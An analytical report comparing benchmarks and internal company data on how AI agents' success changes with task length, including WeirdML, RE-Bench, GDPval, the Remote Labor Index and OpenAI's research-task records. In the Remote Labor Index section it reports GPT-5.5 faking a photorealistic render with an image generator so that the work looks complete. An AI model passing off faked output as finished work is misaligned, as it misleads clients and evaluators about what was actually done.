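WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, such as training a program to recognise shapes among scattered points. Its creator couldn't afford to pay people to attempt the problems, so four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would take. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses these estimates to put the 50% horizon at 24 minutes for GPT-4 and about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon doubled about every 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months.

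The absolute horizons are doubtful. When the benchmark's creator estimated human times for three of the 17 problems, his figures were between a third and an eighth of the models' estimates. Rescaling all the times to match his lowers the horizons by the same factors, but the doubling time lengthens only to 5.7 months. The growth rate is much better supported than the claim that Opus 4.6 can handle 38-hour tasks.

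WeirdML also shows that the score a model has to reach matters apart from how long the task takes a person. Its creator treated reaching 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on a problem as separate tasks, each with its own estimated human time. GPT-5 had a shorter horizon for the high scores than for the low ones. Writing a lot of routine code for a modest score on one problem might take a person as long as finding the clever idea needed for a high score on another, but models have a much larger advantage on the routine code. The difference in horizons may partly reflect errors in the estimated times. Those estimates disagree so much that the slopes of the fitted curves are unreliable too. WeirdML provides evidence that horizons have grown rapidly, but it can't show whether the curves have flattened.

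### How much time or computation a model gets

A model can fail a long task because it lacks the ability or because the test stops it too soon. METR's 2024 RE-Bench study was an early attempt to separate these causes. It compared agents with human experts on AI research problems at several time budgets. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the best agents. Agents at the time gained much less from extra hours than people did.

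Those results are now out of date, since Claude Opus 4.6 almost always succeeded on four of the eight-hour problems in METR's later tests. But the later tests included only long problems, so they can't show whether performance improved more on long problems than on short ones.

Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT models the same budgets of up to 30 million tokens per attempt. On the research-level problems of FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept solving more as the budget grew. A test with a small budget would therefore have understated the newer models' lead.

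McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether newer models gained most on harder tasks. They found this pattern on cyber challenges, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, all of which involve using tools over many turns. They didn't find it on Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench, whose questions the models answered without tools. The result was unclear on SWE-Bench Pro's coding tasks.

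These results support the weak form of the developers' claim more than the strong one. The study rates a task's difficulty by how often models solve it, not by how long it takes a human, and it measures the gain as a change in the probability that a model can solve the task in at least two attempts. By that measure, a parallel shift would produce the same pattern if older models already solved most of the easy tasks.

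Step limits can also have a large effect. On *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of 200 web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200. Doubling the limit multiplied the same model's odds of success by about four. If an evaluator gave a new model a higher limit than an old model, the new model would seem better at tasks that need many steps even if it weren't.

### The results compared

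In the table, "neither" includes benchmarks with too little data to decide between a parallel shift and flattening.

| Benchmark | Length range | Models compared | Gain on short tasks | Gain on long tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | About 8 to 40 minutes, estimated | Models up to early 2025 | Similar in log-odds | Similar in log-odds | Parallel shift |
| GPQA Diamond and Video-MME | Length predicts success poorly for the best models | Models up to early 2025 | Limited near the maximum score | Larger in log-odds | Apparent flattening, possibly a measurement error |
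| AISI's cyber suite | Up to 12 hours | Models from late 2024 to April 2026 | Too close to 100% to measure | Close to 100% for the newest models | Neither |
| AISI's 32-step attack | One task, about 20 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | No short tasks | From no completions to 3 of 10 | Neither |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Up to 6 hours | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 13% to 20%, odds × 1.6 | 6% to 8%, odds × 1.3 | Neither |
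| AppSim-Bench | Up to 5 steps, to 11 or more | GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | 44% to 59%, odds × 1.9 | 14% to 27%, odds × 2.3 | Parallel shift |
| InteractiveBench | Long-horizon and other categories | Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 | 40% to 51%, odds × 1.6 | 20% to 23%, odds × 1.2 | Neither |
| WeirdML | Human times estimated by language models | GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Neither |
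| RE-Bench | Four problems of 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | No short tasks | 25% to 97%, odds × 97 | Neither |
| Cyber challenges, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench | Difficulty, not length | Successive Claude and GPT models | Smaller in probability | Larger in probability, on harder tasks | Neither |

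## Does the pattern hold for ordinary office and freelance work?

The benchmarks discussed so far mostly cover software, cybersecurity, and computer and phone use. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the largest study of how language models do on tasks of different lengths across the rest of the economy. Experienced workers rated the models' output on thousands of tasks from their own occupations.

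The title contrasts two ways automation could arrive. In a crashing wave, the success curve falls steeply with task length, so as it shifts toward longer tasks, models quickly go from failing at almost all tasks of a given length to completing almost all of them. In a rising tide, the curve is nearly level and success improves gradually at every length. Mertens and colleagues conclude that text-based work looks like a rising tide.

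### Sixty thousand ratings

The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each job. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%, which left 63% of the catalogue. GPT-5 then turned the selected tasks into concrete assignments of about 150 words that included all the necessary information. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in up to 700 words.

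People with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that an assignment was realistic, then rated five answers to it without knowing that AI had written them. On the nine-point scale, a 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient, an 8 means it matches the work of an average employee, and a 9 means it is better than that. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks. The raters also estimated how long each assignment would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and one in ten estimates was 25 hours or more.

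The models' answers were at least minimally sufficient 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to 53%. Dividing 0.27 by the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.3) gives a success-curve slope b of 0.12, compared with roughly 0.6 to 1 for models on METR's tasks.

### Newer models and larger models

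Models from 2025 did better than models from 2023 and 2024, by almost the same amount at every task length. The log-odds fell by 0.27 per tenfold increase in length for the newer models and by 0.28 for the older ones. Mertens and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the first version of the study, from April, which found slopes of 0.31 and 0.32 using less than a third of the data (about 17,000 ratings on 3,000 tasks).

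Larger models had their greatest advantage on short tasks, the opposite of what developers claim for new models. For each tenfold increase in task length, the log-odds fell by 0.32 for models with more than 100 billion parameters and by 0.23 for smaller ones. The table compares the two kinds of advantage, using the study's fitted curves.

| Task length | Odds multiply by, larger against smaller models | Odds multiply by, newer against older models |
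|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.53 | 1.44 |
| 4 hours | 1.37 | 1.45 |
| 40 hours | 1.25 | 1.46 |

Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need extra training in how to combine the parts of a long task, which size alone doesn't provide. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, larger models had the greatest advantage on long sequences. But every step in that task depended on earlier ones, and a memo or a staffing plan may contain few such steps.

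The comparison of newer and older models is precise enough to rule out a large extra gain on long tasks. Within the margin of error, the newer models' odds of success improved by at most about 6% more on a task ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the slope changed steadily with release date, which still needs to be done with METR's data. Among the leading models of each quarter, the slope flattened slightly over time, but the change was smaller than its standard error.

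In this kind of work, the ratio of success rates barely rises with task length, so even the weak form of the claim has little support. The next table gives the success rates implied by the study's equation for leading models. The equation assumes a parallel shift, so the odds multiply by 1.67 in every row.

| Task length | Spring 2024 | Summer 2025 | Gain in percentage points | Ratio of success rates |
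|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 65.5% | 76.0% | 10.5 | 1.16 |
| 1.5 hours | 59.9% | 71.4% | 11.5 | 1.19 |
| 8 hours | 54.4% | 66.6% | 12.2 | 1.22 |
| 40 hours | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.6 | 1.26 |

An employer who tried both generations of model on a week's mix of such assignments would find the new one somewhat better at everything.

### Why a small gain makes the horizon leap

The same modest progress looks much larger when measured as a time horizon. The odds of success are (h/T)^b, so multiplying them by 1.67 multiplies the 50% horizon h by 1.67^(1/b), a factor that grows rapidly as the slope b gets smaller.

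| Slope b | Growth in the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 times |
| 0.6 | 2.4 times |
| 0.134 (leading models in the survey) | 46 times |

When a curve is almost level, raising it slightly moves the point where it crosses 50% far to the right. The fitted curve for the leading models of summer 2025 crosses 80% at less than five minutes and 50% at about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work. Since 99% of the tasks in the survey were shorter than about five days, the 1,400-hour figure is an extrapolation.

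The study's 2.7-month doubling time for task length needs the same caution. It is shorter than the 3.6 months in METR's latest results for software tasks, yet the models improved much more slowly. In the survey, the odds of success multiplied by about 1.5 per year. METR's horizon grows about tenfold per year, which multiplies the odds by between 4 and 10 if the slope is between 0.6 and 1.

The estimates of the horizon are also unstable. In April, Mertens and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.8 months and a 50% horizon of three to four hours for the leading models of spring 2024. The equation in the July version gives 20 to 30 hours for the same horizon. The estimated gain in success rates hardly changed. It was 8 to 11 percentage points per year in April and 7.9 to 10 in July. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

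### The projection to 2030

If progress continues at the pace of 2024 and 2025, Mertens and colleagues expect leading models to produce minimally sufficient answers to most of these tasks 88 to 97% of the time by 2030, depending on task length. They expect 85 to 96% for work as good as an average employee's, and 78 to 91% for better work. In April they had projected 80 to 95% by 2029 at the minimal standard. Near-perfect success at the average employee's standard would take until about 2035.

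The projection extends a trend of about 15 months over more than four years. It assumes that the log-odds keep rising in a straight line and that the slope stays the same. A different type of curve gave similar results, but both curves could be wrong near 100%, where there is little data. Mertens and colleagues call the projection an upper bound, since growth in computing power, hardware and algorithms may slow. The projection also covers only tasks that passed the GPT-4 filter, and it assumes someone has already gathered the information a model needs.

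Their equation implies a success rate of about 80% on a task of median length by the end of 2026, up from 57% in spring 2024. Researchers could check this long before 2030 with a new round of ratings using current models.

### Freelance projects that take days

The survey's models wrote a single short text, whereas much paid work produces a file that a client will use. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 240 projects of that kind, built by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Freelancers had already done most of the projects, which include product animations, architectural drawings and data analysis, for paying clients. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each project, with a median of 11.5.

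An agent gets the client's brief and input files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agree with one another more than 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, and the best agent reached 2.5% when the benchmark launched in October 2025.

The latest published results, from July 2026, are much higher. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give the top score as 16.1%.

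Part of the rise since launch comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. Fable 5's odds of success were about twice those of Opus 4.8, which ran under nearly the same conditions. This comparison is better evidence of improvement in the models than the sixfold rise since launch.

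The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals and found that every model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length, so it chose not to calculate time horizons. It notes that models still cannot do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

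Fable 5 completed only about 38 projects, but that is enough to detect a slope like those on METR's tasks. With a slope of 0.6 and the same overall score, it would have completed roughly 18 of the 60 projects in the shortest quarter and 4 of the 60 in the longest. However, if the longest projects were mostly of a type that models do well, success could fall with length within each type but not overall.

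The Center's results also show that automatic grading can overstate progress. The Center built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, whose work human evaluators had passed 3.3% of the time. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, two to three times the scores human evaluators gave them. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a photorealistic view of a bathroom, which evaluators could catch only by opening the crude 3D model the view was supposed to come from.

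### Office tasks judged against a professional's work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations created from their own work, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. OpenAI used 220 of these tasks for its published comparisons. The median time for a professional to complete one was 5 hours, and the longest was 100 hours. Experts in each occupation compare unlabelled work by a model and a professional, then choose the better one or declare a tie.

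At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham. Newer models may well have scored higher.

Unlike in the Remote Labor Index, task length mattered in GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models' win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. They don't compare older and newer models at each length, so the result doesn't show whether the decline has become less steep. The decline may also be partly because the professionals that models were compared with spent more hours on the longer tasks, which may have made their work better.

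Models also improved much faster on GDPval than in the survey over almost the same period. OpenAI's win rate rose from 12.5% with GPT-4o (May 2024) to 39% with GPT-5 (August 2025). That multiplied the odds by 4.5, compared with 1.7 for leading models in the survey. Many GDPval tasks require spreadsheets, slides and other files, which models had only recently learned to produce well. A study limited to short texts would miss most of that improvement.

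### Why does length matter so much less than in METR's tests?

The survey's use of older models, its lenient passing standard and its subject matter do not explain its flat curve. The models included GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which all had slopes between 0.8 and 1 on METR's tasks. The curve is even flatter at stricter passing standards. With a rating of 9 as the threshold, the log-odds of passing fell by only 0.21 per tenfold increase in task length. For computer and mathematical occupations, the log-odds fell by 0.29 per tenfold increase, close to the average for all jobs.

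Pooling many models can flatten a curve, since strong models succeed on long tasks and weak ones fail on short tasks. But when Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each model, the curves were generally no steeper. Pooling probably did affect their comparison with METR, though. They refitted METR's data and got a fall of 1.08 per tenfold increase, or a b of 0.47, which is less steep than METR's curves for individual models. The true difference is therefore larger than the fourfold one they report.

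Errors in the estimated durations also flatten a curve and could explain much more, but only if they were larger than Mertens and colleagues consider plausible. They assumed the true slope was 1.08 and added random errors to the durations in their survey. The slope shrank to 0.27 only when the typical error reached a factor of 5.5.

But their simulation treats the reported durations as correct and adds errors to them, which makes the simulated durations far more spread out than the reported ones. If the reported durations already contain the errors, much smaller errors would be enough to shrink the slope to a quarter. Three-quarters of the variance in the logarithm of reported time would have to be error, which, given the spread in the survey, means a typical error of a factor of about 2.4. METR's own estimates of task length are typically off by a factor of about 2.

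Four-fifths of the assignments would then actually take between one and seven hours. That range is narrow but not absurd for tasks that fit into 150 words. But matching METR's curves for individual models would require 80 to 90% of the variance to be error, which is much harder to believe. The slope was the same for people who passed every attention check and those who failed one, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the problem.

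Inconsistent ratings flatten the curve too, because random misjudgements pull every success rate towards 50%. In GDPval, two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If we treat their verdicts as pass or fail and their mistakes as independent, each was wrong about 18% of the time. The same error rate in the survey would reduce the slope by about a third. Raters may also have trouble seeing what is missing from an answer, since they can read 600 words in a few minutes but can't check the week of analysis that should support the answer.

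Task selection may have had a similar effect. GPT-5 checked whether a language model could complete each assignment and rewrote those that failed. If long assignments failed more often because they needed outside files or conversations with colleagues, the ones that remained were unusually easy for their length.

The most important difference is probably that the survey's models wrote only one reply to each assignment, whether it would take a person ten minutes or a week, so errors had little opportunity to compound. Mertens and colleagues formalize this by assuming that the number of critical steps in a task grows in proportion to T^γ, where T is the time the task would take a person, and that a model succeeds if it completes all of them before its first fatal error. The slope of the success curve is then proportional to γ. If a METR task that is ten times as long has ten times as many critical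 steps, a slope one-quarter as steep implies that a survey task ten times as long has only 1.8 times as many. This assumes that models' luck varies equally in both settings.

Yet the single reply can't be the whole explanation, because agents on the Remote Labor Index work for hours and their success doesn't decline with task length either. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten public projects and concluded that they take people so long mainly because of fiddly details. An animator may spend days adjusting shapes and timings that a program can set in seconds, and a mistake in one part doesn't necessarily spoil the others. The time a task takes people predicts failure where it reflects a chain of dependent steps, as in debugging, but much less well where it reflects the amount of manual work. So the claim that newer models gain most on long tasks means little for an occupation until someone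 shows that its longer tasks are harder for models.

All three studies also give the model nearly everything it needs to know, which removes much of what makes office work complex. OpenAI tested how much this matters by shortening GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Patwardhan and colleagues report the experiment only for GPT-5, so it doesn't show whether newer models lose less when instructions are vague.

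## Does it hold for real work inside AI companies?

Researchers at AI companies give agents parts of their own unfinished projects, sometimes with vague instructions. Unlike the people who set the office and freelance tasks, they don't choose the requests to make a good test. OpenAI has published its agents' success rates on such work over several months, broken down by task length. The company is assessing its own product, but its records are the most direct evidence so far on whether the developers' claim holds for real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing data of the same detail and quality.

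### How OpenAI counted successes

In September 2026, OpenAI reported success rates for tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents between January and July. It counted anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI agent classified the tasks as successes or failures. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Task length was an estimate of how long a person would take.

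The records leave out uncertain outcomes, so they favour work that is easy to check and may miss some of the most complex requests. The estimates of human time could also be several times too high, as language models' estimates on WeirdML seem to have been. But as with METR's human times, an error shared by all tasks wouldn't distort the comparison between shorter and longer ones.

The November report gives success rates without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI had updated its method, so the figures from the two reports don't form one series. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, so researchers get finished work from agents more often than the unaided rates suggest. Some researchers may also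 have intervened because they had changed their minds, even though the agent was doing fine.

### Which tasks improved most?

The table shows the four measures from the start of the report, calculated from OpenAI's November figures. It also gives the gain in odds as a difference in log-odds.

| | Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | Tasks of 4 to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success in March | 23% | 13% |
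| Unaided success in October | 46% | 35% |
| Gain in percentage points | 23 | 22 |
| Ratio of success rates | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Cut in failures | 30% | 25% |
| Odds multiply by | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.05 | 1.28 |

The agents gained slightly more on the shorter tasks in percentage points and failures avoided, but more on the longer tasks in log-odds and the ratio of success rates. A parallel shift, with equal log-odds gains at every task length, would also have produced a higher ratio on the longer tasks. But the larger log-odds gain on those tasks suggests flattening, the strong form of the claim, in which success falls less steeply as tasks get longer.

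Comparing the two groups of tasks gives an estimate of the success curve's slope. Tasks in the second group are about twice as long as those in the first. In March, the odds of success were half as high on the longer tasks, which gives a slope b of 1.0. In October, they were 37% lower, which gives a slope of 0.66. If the typical tasks took 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours and 13 minutes between March and October.

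Rounding in the published percentages can't explain the difference between the two gains, but chance could. If every session were independent, OpenAI would need about 1,600 sessions for each of the four success rates to distinguish a difference of this size from zero. Sessions by the same researcher on the same project are probably similar, which would raise the number needed.

Impossible requests explain little of the flattening here, although they can create false flattening, as broken benchmark tasks do. If 15% of the requests in each group were impossible, the odds of success on the rest would have multiplied by 3.2 for the shorter tasks and 3.9 for the longer ones, so most of the difference between the groups would remain.

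The classifier's mistakes could matter more. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, assignments that seem finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge was far too lenient with the newest models' freelance projects. If OpenAI's classifier made no mistakes in March but by October was wrongly passing a tenth of the failures on the longer tasks, the true October success rate on those tasks would be 28%. The odds of success would then have multiplied by only 2.6, less than on the shorter tasks, and the flattening would disappear.

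A constant error would have the opposite effect. If the classifier wrongly passed a tenth of all failures in both months and both groups, the true odds would have multiplied by about 4 on the shorter tasks and 11 on the longer ones. Without a human check of the classifier at each task length and date, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's figures overstate or understate the flattening.

### The agents had different work and more computation

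OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise in success doesn't measure better models alone. The September report shows one such change. Between January and August, agent use grew in every category of research work, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. In the November figures, these are the kinds of work that agents do best:

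| Kind of work | Unaided success, August to October |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Some of these categories are broader than others. The figures for technical questions and environments come from the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and those for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar. Inference and serving code is the software that runs a finished model for its users.

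A change in the mix of requests could have produced a sizeable part of the gain. If agents succeed at 75% of monitoring and technical questions and 30% of everything else, then increasing monitoring and technical questions from 10% to 30% of requests would raise overall success from about 35% to 44% without any improvement in the models. The change in mix could also produce flattening if most of the additional monitoring fell among the longer tasks. Watching a training run may take a person all day, but much of that time is waiting, so the task doesn't necessarily involve a long chain of dependent steps.

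The kind of work also matters a lot compared with length. The odds of success were 11 times as high for monitoring as for inference code. At October's slope, a task would have to become about 40 times as long for the odds to fall by that factor. This comparison is rough because the kinds of work may themselves differ in typical length. Still, a manager deciding what to delegate would learn more from this table than from an estimate of the hours involved.

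Agents also used much more computation. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in October they ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. Most of this growth could be additional tasks, but agents may also be spending longer on each one. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often make better use of large token budgets, so larger budgets may have helped most on hard tasks. This is still real progress for a research manager, but March's agents might have done better with October's budgets.

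### Naam's case against the benchmarks

Naam draws a much less favourable conclusion from the same records. In a post published the same day as METR's November report, he estimates that the 80% horizon on real research tasks at OpenAI is about 16 minutes. OpenAI's data imply a lower figure, which he raised to allow for vague or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. He estimates about 9 minutes for Google, based on a similar chart Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon. That chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether Google's agents are improving.

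He compares these horizons with what benchmarks would predict. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with each gain of about five ECI points. By this conversion, the models' 80% horizons should be roughly nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real ones.

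Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would soon make up for a gap of this size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest pace. His stronger argument is that the gap is widening. Between June and October, he writes, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than predicted by the METR trend or by AI 2027, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress. If so, models' gains on benchmark tasks are only partly carrying over to real work, and the difference grows with each new model.

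Newsroom America reports that OpenAI, too, finds its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. The open questions are how large the gap is and whether it is growing.

### How large is the gap?

Part of the gap comes from OpenAI and METR measuring human time differently. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, while METR's testers are newcomers who, by Naam's own account, may take up to ten times as long as an expert. If OpenAI's estimates refer to an experienced insider, METR's horizons must be divided by up to ten for a fair comparison. The full tenfold adjustment would reduce the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps to about 3-fold and 4-fold.

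Ten is the upper limit, and it's unclear whether OpenAI's estimates refer to insiders, because the September report mentions only the time "a human" would take. If an insider is typically four times faster, the gaps are still 8 and 10. If the estimates were too high, the real gap would be larger than Naam's.

Some of the gap may also come from the conversion. In the chart Naam uses, the longest 80% horizon METR measured is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The nine hours for OpenAI is an extrapolation, and an error of five ECI points would double or halve it. OpenAI's 16 minutes is 15 times shorter than the 4 hours, although Mythos Preview is an older model from a different company.

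Vague and impossible requests affect an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. The table shows the measured horizons of a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours on solvable tasks and a slope of 1.

| Share of impossible requests | Measured 80% horizon | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 5% | 23 minutes | 108 minutes |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 96 minutes |
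| 15% | 8 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 20% | None | 72 minutes |

If a fifth of requests are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% success even on the shortest tasks. METR corrects or removes faulty tasks, so this problem affects its time horizons less.

Naam writes that the uncertainty in his adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But the table shows that the 80% horizon can halve when the share of impossible requests rises by five percentage points, and that share is hard to estimate so precisely. The difference between 16 minutes and 9 minutes is also weak evidence about which company has the better agents, because he adjusted OpenAI's figure.

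These corrections would probably make the gap much smaller than 33, but I see no reason to expect it to vanish. Real requests often lack the clear goals that benchmark tasks have. METR found lower success on its messier tasks, and messiness would only have to cut the odds of success to between a third and a half of what they would otherwise be to produce a threefold gap in horizons.

### Is the gap widening?

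Real work seems to be falling further behind the benchmarks at an 80% success rate than at 50%. Extending the two curves estimated above down to short tasks gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a pace at which it would double every 19 months. The 50% horizon on the same curves doubled in about five months, compared with 3.6 months on METR's tasks. Over the seven months, real work would have fallen behind METR's trend by a factor of 1.5 at the 50% level and 3 at the 80% level.

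These horizons are rough because the curves are based on two groups of tasks, both much longer than the 80% horizons. But they show that the 80% horizon can grow slowly while success on long tasks improves a lot. When a curve flattens, success improves least on short tasks, where the 80% horizon lies. Naam's evidence of slow progress and the apparent flattening in OpenAI's figures may therefore reflect the same change.

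The comparison changes again when we use the odds of success. At METR's latest pace, horizons grow 3.9-fold in seven months, which multiplies the odds by 2.2 to 3.9 for slopes of 0.6 to 1. On OpenAI's real tasks, the odds multiplied by 2.9 and 3.6. The agents therefore improved about as fast on tasks of two to eight hours as METR's trend implies. This counts against Naam's claim that progress on real work is much slower, but it doesn't affect his point about the size of the gap.

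Researchers may also have delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide progress. Suppose that in March half of the two-to-four-hour requests were routine and half were difficult, and agents succeeded on 40% of the routine ones and 6% of the difficult ones. Overall success would be 23%. By October, agents might succeed on 80% of routine requests and 30% of difficult ones. With the same mix, overall success would be 55%, but if difficult requests had grown to about two thirds of the total, it would be 46%.

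There is some evidence for such a change. OpenAI reported in September that delegating higher-level and longer tasks had become more common during the year. Agents' running time also rose elevenfold, which suggests that researchers now hand over work they used to do themselves. But the growth in monitoring and technical questions would have raised success rates, and the published figures don't show which effect was larger.

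OpenAI could separate the two by rerunning a sample of March's requests with October's agents, using the same files and computation budget. If researchers then judged both sets of results without knowing which agent produced them, the classifier's mistakes would no longer affect the comparison.

### Work that a program can't score

Automatic tests check only what their writers thought to test. A program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, lack documentation or break its project's conventions. This fits METR's finding that agents do worse when judged on their output as a whole than on automatic tests alone.

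If reviewers reject half of the solutions that pass the tests, regardless of task length, then an agent that passes the tests 90% of the time at a given length produces acceptable work only 45% of the time. Tasks of that length are then beyond its 50% horizon as well as its 80% horizon. This may explain part of the gap Naam describes, to the extent that OpenAI's classifier detects such faults.

Human review can also change which tasks seem to have improved most. Suppose reviewers rejected half of the passing work from each of the two hypothetical models at the start of the report, which have horizons of 1 and 4 hours. On 15-minute tasks, their success rates would fall from 80% and 94% to 40% and 47%, so the newer model's odds of success would be only 1.3 times the older model's. On 16-hour tasks, they would still be 3.7 times as high. The newer model's lead in log-odds would then grow with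 task length, but only because reviewers still rejected half of both models' passing work on easy tasks.

METR's judgment tasks of November 2026 go further, since they may have no tests to pass. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if the bar means competent work and a useful design has to be better than that, but the article doesn't define the bar.

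Models have thus improved at a vague task, but nobody can say whether they improved faster or slower than at coding, because the two verdicts are ranks and can't be used to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test on long, complex work. Researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down the papers' main research questions, and agents got six days and thousands of dollars of computation to answer them. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

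The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of low-quality or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. More time wouldn't obviously have helped, because both runs ended with hours left and less than half of the budget spent. The agents' own reviews had raised many of the experts' objections, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. In many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, agents also had the feedback they needed and didn't use it.

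Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The test didn't include an earlier generation of agents, so it shows that such work remains difficult but not how fast agents are improving at it.

OpenAI's interviews with its researchers allow an informal comparison between two models. According to Infobae, pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. Some also complained that agents lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

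Results are less encouraging on TASTE, Anthropic's benchmark of taste in AI safety research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that once a shortcut to the answers is removed, scores decline over time and end up below chance. He suggests that the models' choices may reflect a different research philosophy from that of the people who wrote the answers. If so, the falling scores could reflect growing disagreement rather than declining ability.

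The way models are trained is a reason to expect slower progress on such work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. This suits these fields to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Choosing a research direction offers no such quick reward. OpenAI's success rates also cover little of this work, because high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

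## How is the trend turned into a date for automation?

METR's time horizons have doubled at a fairly steady rate. Forecasters can therefore ask how many more doublings would bring them to some length that matters, such as a month of work, and how long those doublings would take. If the best horizon today is h and it doubles every D months, it will be h × 2^(t/D) after t months. Setting this equal to the target and solving for t gives

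time needed = doubling time × log2(target / start)

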